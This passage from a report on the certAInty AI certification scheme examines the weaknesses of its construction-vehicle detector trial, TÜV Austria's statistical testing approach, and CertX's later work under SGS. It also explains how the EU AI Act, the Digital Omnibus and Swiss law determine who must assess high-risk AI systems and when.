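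Precision was also an odd choice for the only target, because it doesn't count the vehicles that a detector misses. The model missed 38% of the dump trucks, although they were the second most common class. If the system were meant to stop a machine before it hits another vehicle, recall would matter more.

The two mAP rows in the paper appear to be swapped. A box that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one, so mAP@50-95 can't be higher than mAP@50, yet it is higher for six of the seven classes. Swapping the rows would fix those six but create the same problem for rollers, so at least one other number is probably wrong. The accepted manuscript, Billeter's *Certification scheme for AI based systems* (2024), contains the same values.

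For the robustness tests, the team altered the photographs in 13 ways to represent conditions in the ODD. Eight concern the camera and lighting: two kinds of noise, brightness, contrast, rotation, blur, motion blur, and blooming, in which strong light spills into neighbouring areas. The other five are snow, fog, rain, sand and dust, each applied at five strengths. The accepted manuscript gives the ranges, such as rotation by up to 10 degrees either way and contrast between 80% and 120% of the original. The team also combined disturbances, because some, such as rain and motion blur, can occur together.

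Billeter and colleagues write that the disturbances had a significant impact on performance, especially in combination, but they publish no figures, so a reader can't tell how far recall fell in heavy fog, for example. They say the next step is to set target ranges for each condition based on these results. This is reasonable for a first exploration, but in a certification it would let an applicant choose targets that its model already meets. The certifier would have to insist that the targets be set before testing.

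### TÜV Austria's statistical tests

Under the TÜV Austria approach that Schweighofer and colleagues describe, the developer must first define the application domain precisely, including a procedure for drawing random samples from it. The developer must also derive minimum performance requirements from the intended use, the law and a risk analysis. A statistical test on independently sampled data then has to show that the system exceeds those requirements.

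Their example is a classifier that must be more than 90% accurate. Suppose it gets 94 of 100 test images right. A classifier whose true accuracy was exactly 90% would do at least that well by luck about 12% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit, so the classifier doesn't pass. With 188 correct out of 200, the observed accuracy is the same, but the probability falls to about 3% and the classifier passes.

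By the same calculation, the construction trial could have established little about rare vehicles, because its test set contained about 23 mobile cranes. Suppose a certifier required a recall above 90% and the detector found all 23. A detector with a true recall of exactly 90% would do that about 9% of the time, so even a perfect score would not be enough to show that the requirement was met. The detector would have to find 29 cranes without missing any. Schweighofer and colleagues also want assessors to correct for testing several requirements on the same data, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. With a standard correction for seven vehicle classes, the required number of cranes rises to 47.

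Independent sampling is at least as important as the size of the test set. If frames from one video end up in both the training and the test data, the model is in effect tested partly on data it was trained on. Schweighofer and colleagues encountered this problem in their audits. Billeter and colleagues made sure that each part of their data had the same mix of vehicle classes, but they don't mention keeping all images from a site in the same part.

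The clearest disagreement is about simulated conditions. Schweighofer and colleagues consider it a typical mistake for developers to simulate operating conditions with filters instead of collecting images under those conditions. Both certAInty trials relied on such simulations. But a simulation lets the assessor change the fog density and nothing else, and photographing every vehicle in every kind of weather would be expensive. Simulations are also good at finding faults. According to *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), all 38 categories of image disturbance the study tested exposed robustness problems in driver-assistance systems.

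The simulations are better suited to rejecting a system than to approving one. Failure in simulated fog is a good reason to withhold a certificate, but a detector that passes may still fail in real fog, which also wets the lens and changes how people drive. A certifier would therefore need at least some real images to check the simulations against.

TÜV Austria's method has limits too. It defines the domain in words, which people can interpret differently, and its statistical result no longer holds if conditions change after the test. Its certificate is not part of an accredited scheme. But unlike either certAInty trial, the method has a clear rule for when a model fails.

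### The confidential cases and autonomous driving

Both trials were demonstrations, which fairly answers much of this criticism. Denzel and colleagues wanted to show an assessment on a small subset of objectives, and Billeter and colleagues describe their construction case as hypothetical. An arbitrary target and a mediocre model are acceptable for that purpose. The trials do show that a team can turn a general requirement into specific tests and measured results.

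The team also worked with AI applications from industrial partners. These partners asked to remain anonymous, so Denzel and colleagues chose a published example unrelated to them. Weng's slides mark the industrial cases as confidential and describe them only as computer vision, in the high-risk and limited-risk categories. These cases may have been much more demanding than the published trials, but nobody outside the project can check. Autischer (2025) avoided this problem by assessing an existing open-source system, using mainly Fraunhofer's catalogue, and publishing the difficulties.

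Later descriptions of the trials are more confident than the results justify. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues write that the two published cases demonstrate the scheme's effectiveness in real-world scenarios. ZHAW's *Developing a framework for certifying AI systems* presents the detection of construction vehicles in various weather conditions as a real-world example. The photographs were real, but the weather was simulated and no one was using the detector. Neither trial includes data from systems in use, such as on-site error rates that could be compared with the assessment results, which would be needed to show that a certificate predicts safe operation.

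Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues mention only the skin-lesion and construction cases. ZHAW's 2025 poster adds a third, autonomous driving, and states that the team validated the workflow in all three. The poster doesn't identify the vehicle function, data or model used in the driving case, and gives no results for it. The case may be one of the confidential industrial ones, since those also involved computer vision, but ZHAW has not confirmed this.

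## Use of the scheme and its place in EU and Swiss law, 2025 to 2026

### CertX after the project

SGS announced its purchase of CertX on 16 December 2024, the month certAInty ended. SGS was aiming for at least CHF 200 million in additional revenue from its "Digital Trust" services by 2027, and saw room for CertX to expand in Europe and North America. The purchase gave CertX, which had ten people, access to a group with about 99,000 staff and facilities in 119 countries.

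The evidence that certAInty is in use comes from ZHAW. In an undated news item, ZHAW says that CertX has made the framework the basis for its services and offers independent evaluations of AI systems in Switzerland. A short article in ZHAW's annual report repeats this.

SGS, CertX's new owner, describes the services without mentioning certAInty. SGS's *Data & Artificial Intelligence* advertises AI conformity assessments "powered by CertX" for cars, healthcare, industrial machinery and finance. It lists the standards and frameworks they follow, including ISO/IEC 5338 on the AI life cycle, ISO/IEC 24027 on bias, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the AI Act. SGS has not confirmed ZHAW's account, but ZHAW could still be right, because the team built certAInty from documents of this kind and clients are more likely to recognise an ISO number than the name of a research project.

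Neither ZHAW nor SGS has announced a certificate issued under certAInty, named a client that CertX assessed with it, or reported that the scheme has been accredited. CertX may well have used it in confidence, as it did with the industrial cases during the project. The full catalogue of objectives and MOCs is not public, so another certifier could not adopt the scheme from the published papers.

According to ZHAW's annual report, the certAInty researchers won the best paper prize at the Swiss Conference on Data Science in 2024. ZHAW also announced a course for IEEE CertifAIEd assessors, to start in May, probably in 2025. CertifAIEd is a separate certification programme on the ethics of AI systems, run by the engineering association IEEE. It covers bias and privacy, which the certAInty team had postponed.

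The ZHAW School of Engineering later signed a memorandum of understanding with CERTAIN, a European centre for trusted AI with a name similar to certAInty's. CERTAIN gives the dates as 30 and 31 October but does not give the year, which was most likely 2025. The memorandum covers joint research, academic exchange, training, and work on standards and policy. Chavarriaga, who had led certAInty, appears with the signed document, but CERTAIN does not mention the scheme.

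### Generative AI and automated audits

In October 2025 CertX became the primary assessment provider for RobustifAI, an EU project on generative AI with a budget of EUR 7.3 million. According to SGS, the project will run for three years and has 18 partners from Switzerland, India and more than ten EU countries. The partners want to develop a method for designing and deploying reliable generative AI in systems that combine software, machines and people, and plan to test it in cars, service robots and cybersecurity.

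This assessment is harder than those in the certAInty trials. The skin-lesion model chose among nine categories, so an assessor could count its errors. A language model in a service robot can answer the same request correctly in many ways, and it can invent facts, so the assessor has to define an error before measuring how often errors occur. SGS does not say whether CertX will use any part of certAInty for this work.

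In July 2026 SGS and CertX presented a system that uses AI to help auditors. According to SGS (2026), the system turns standards and regulations into structured, machine-readable requirements, then checks a client's documents and risk assessments against them. It flags missing evidence and inconsistencies, and can draft documents for the certification file. Human experts make the final decision. The system also covers cybersecurity and functional safety. The World Economic Forum features it on MINDS, a platform for uses of AI.

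Like certAInty's Jira catalogue, the 2026 system links evidence to separate requirements, but SGS does not connect the system to the catalogue. The system helps with the documents rather than automating tests of the model, as certAInty's pipeline does.

SGS reports substantial time savings in controlled scenarios but gives no figures. It also gives no error rates, the most important of which would be how often the system misses a gap that an experienced auditor would find. Leaving the final decision to a human only partly solves the problem of missed gaps, because an auditor who relies on the system's list to save time is less likely to find a gap that is not on it.

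### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, but the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, can often carry out the assessment itself. ZHAW's news item is therefore wrong about many of these systems when it states that the Act introduces "mandatory certification for high-risk AI systems".

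A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The list covers eight areas and includes software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the law requires providers to use internal control, a procedure without a notified body (European Commission, *Article 43*). The provider checks its own quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules.

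Biometrics, the remaining area, includes remote identification and emotion recognition. Here the provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, for all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body has to assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. The Commission can extend assessment by a notified body to the other seven areas, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

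For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law governing that product, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amended Article 43, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that a product does not need a notified body merely because it contains a high-risk AI system.

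Another group of products, including cars, trains and aircraft, is almost entirely outside these procedures. The EU intends to add AI requirements to the existing approval rules for each sector instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added machinery to this group in July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

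This weakens the commercial case for certAInty, because CertX's established business is in functional safety for cars, railways and industrial equipment. Clients in these industries will still need evidence that their AI is safe, but mostly under other laws. The Machinery Regulation, for example, requires a notified body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning.

| System | Who assesses it | AI requirements apply from |
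|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face recognition | The provider if it has applied the necessary standards or specifications, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Skin-lesion classifier | A notified body, under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Detector that stops an excavator | Depends on the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

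The same detector would not be a safety component if it only counted trucks for a site manager. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### How the skin-lesion classifier would be assessed

The certAInty team's skin-lesion model makes a good example, although nobody has announced plans to sell it. Suppose a company wants to offer it to clinics in the EU:

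1. The company states the intended purpose. A physician will use the output to decide on treatment, so the software is a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745.
2. The company determines the risk class. Software that informs a diagnosis is normally at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, as a missed melanoma could. Every class from IIa upwards needs a notified body.
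3. The classifier is therefore high-risk under the AI Act, because it is a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment.
4. The company chooses a notified body with the right scope. In the new EU list of codes, the relevant ones are AIP 0111 for medical devices and AIH 0204 for AI that processes images and video.
5. The notified body assesses the device under medical device law. It also checks the AI requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company can include the AI Act's quality management requirements in the system it already needs as a device manufacturer.
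6. If the company later makes a substantial modification, the classifier needs a new assessment. For a model that keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment do not count.

A notified body for medical devices can assess high-risk AI before it is designated under the AI Act if the authorities checked its independence and competence when they approved it for devices. It must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

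certAInty could help the company prepare for the fifth step. Its tests with noise and changes in brightness are relevant to robustness, and its questions about explanations to transparency. But medical device law also requires clinical evidence, and the notified body would have to reach its own conclusion even if CertX had already issued a certificate.

### The new dates

ZHAW's news item gives the Act's original dates, under which it would become fully applicable on 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the Omnibus, the rules were delayed because the technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late.

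The annual report states that the EU will require AI systems such as those in autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis to be certified from August 2026. This was wrong even under the original timetable, which set August 2027 as the date for AI in medical devices. The Act left road vehicles to their own approval rules.

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require any provider to complete a high-risk conformity assessment. Any company that has bought an AI assessment from CertX since the project ended has done so voluntarily, to satisfy a customer, or to prepare for the law.

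The Act also exempts many systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply. If a company sells the first unit of its skin-lesion classifier before 2 August 2028, it can generally keep selling the same model without an AI Act assessment until it significantly changes the design. It still has to comply with medical device law. Providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major changes afterwards, which could reduce demand for assessments in the first few years.

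### Harmonised standards

The AI Act's requirements are general. For instance, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not set a figure or a test. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission checks each one against the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If it approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still show that the system does not comply.

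The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. To save time, they decided in October 2025 to skip the final formal vote on a delayed standard if the earlier public consultation was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that the committee will address consultation comments in the next version. Providers get the standards sooner, but the first versions may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

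By October 2026 one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had completed the process. It came out in July, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), and its reference appeared in the Official Journal in October. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* gives 14 October as the date it took effect. The standard covers the provider's organisation, such as its procedures and responsibilities, but does not set accuracy or robustness requirements for a particular model.

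To avoid a notified body, a face-recognition company would need standards for the requirements on the AI system itself, not only one on quality management. If the standards for the system are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has not issued common specifications instead, every provider of high-risk biometric AI will need a notified body.

Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists standards still in development, including drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision. The computer vision draft, prEN 18281, could matter most for certAInty because both published trials used computer vision. If it becomes a harmonised standard, providers will have a strong legal reason to use its methods. The certAInty team would then have to update its technical guidance and revise any objective that conflicts with the standard.

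### What a voluntary certificate can do

A certAInty certificate would not give a presumption of conformity, because the scheme is not a harmonised standard. The certificate would not replace a notified body's assessment or the provider's own declaration, or prevent an authority from investigating the system. SGS also offers certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and the same is true of that certification.

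The law gives some other assessments this kind of effect. Under the Omnibus, for example, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. There is no comparable rule for a private scheme like certAInty.

ZHAW also overstates how closely certAInty matches the Act when it writes that the Act focuses on exactly the same dimensions. The Act has detailed requirements on data quality and bias, while the published breakdown of certAInty has no separate area for either. A provider could therefore pass a certAInty assessment and still have important work to do to comply with the Act.

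A voluntary assessment is probably most useful to a provider that has to assess its own system. For example, a company can sell software for ranking job applicants without an outside examination, and the developers may be too confident in it. CertX could check whether the test data resemble real applicants and whether the accuracy target is reasonable, and the company could include the results in its technical documentation. An employer choosing between two products might also prefer the one that an independent assessor had tested. The benefit is smaller if a notified body is involved anyway. A provider may then find problems earlier, but it pays for two assessments.

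### Switzerland

On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible. It plans to limit rules for all sectors to matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It asked for a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026. This approach differs from the framework similar to the AI Act that ZHAW expects Switzerland to introduce.

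The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and applies mainly to public authorities and private organisations acting for them. It does not create a system of product assessments with notified bodies. The Swiss legislation will not create the general market for AI certificates that ZHAW's comparison with the EU suggests unless it goes well beyond the convention. Requirements like those in the AI Act could still enter Swiss law through product rules, which Switzerland often aligns with EU law to make trade easier.

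As ZHAW says, Swiss companies selling AI systems in the EU must comply with the AI Act. The Act allows assessment bodies from outside the EU to act as notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU that covers this work, so SAS accreditation alone does not qualify a Swiss certifier.

Switzerland and the EU have an agreement on the mutual recognition of conformity assessments, but it works by product sector and has to be updated when the law changes. It had no chapter on the AI Act when the Federal Council made its decision in 2025. When the EU's new medical device rules took effect in May 2021, the two sides had not updated that part of the agreement, so the EU stopped recognising certificates from Swiss bodies. The maker of a skin-lesion classifier in Zurich would therefore need a notified body in the EU, even if CertX in Fribourg had already tested the model.

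CertX could try to enter this market through its German company, or SGS could use another of its EU companies. Either company would need a member state to designate it for the relevant types of AI. SGS does not mention an application for designation in its announcements about CertX.
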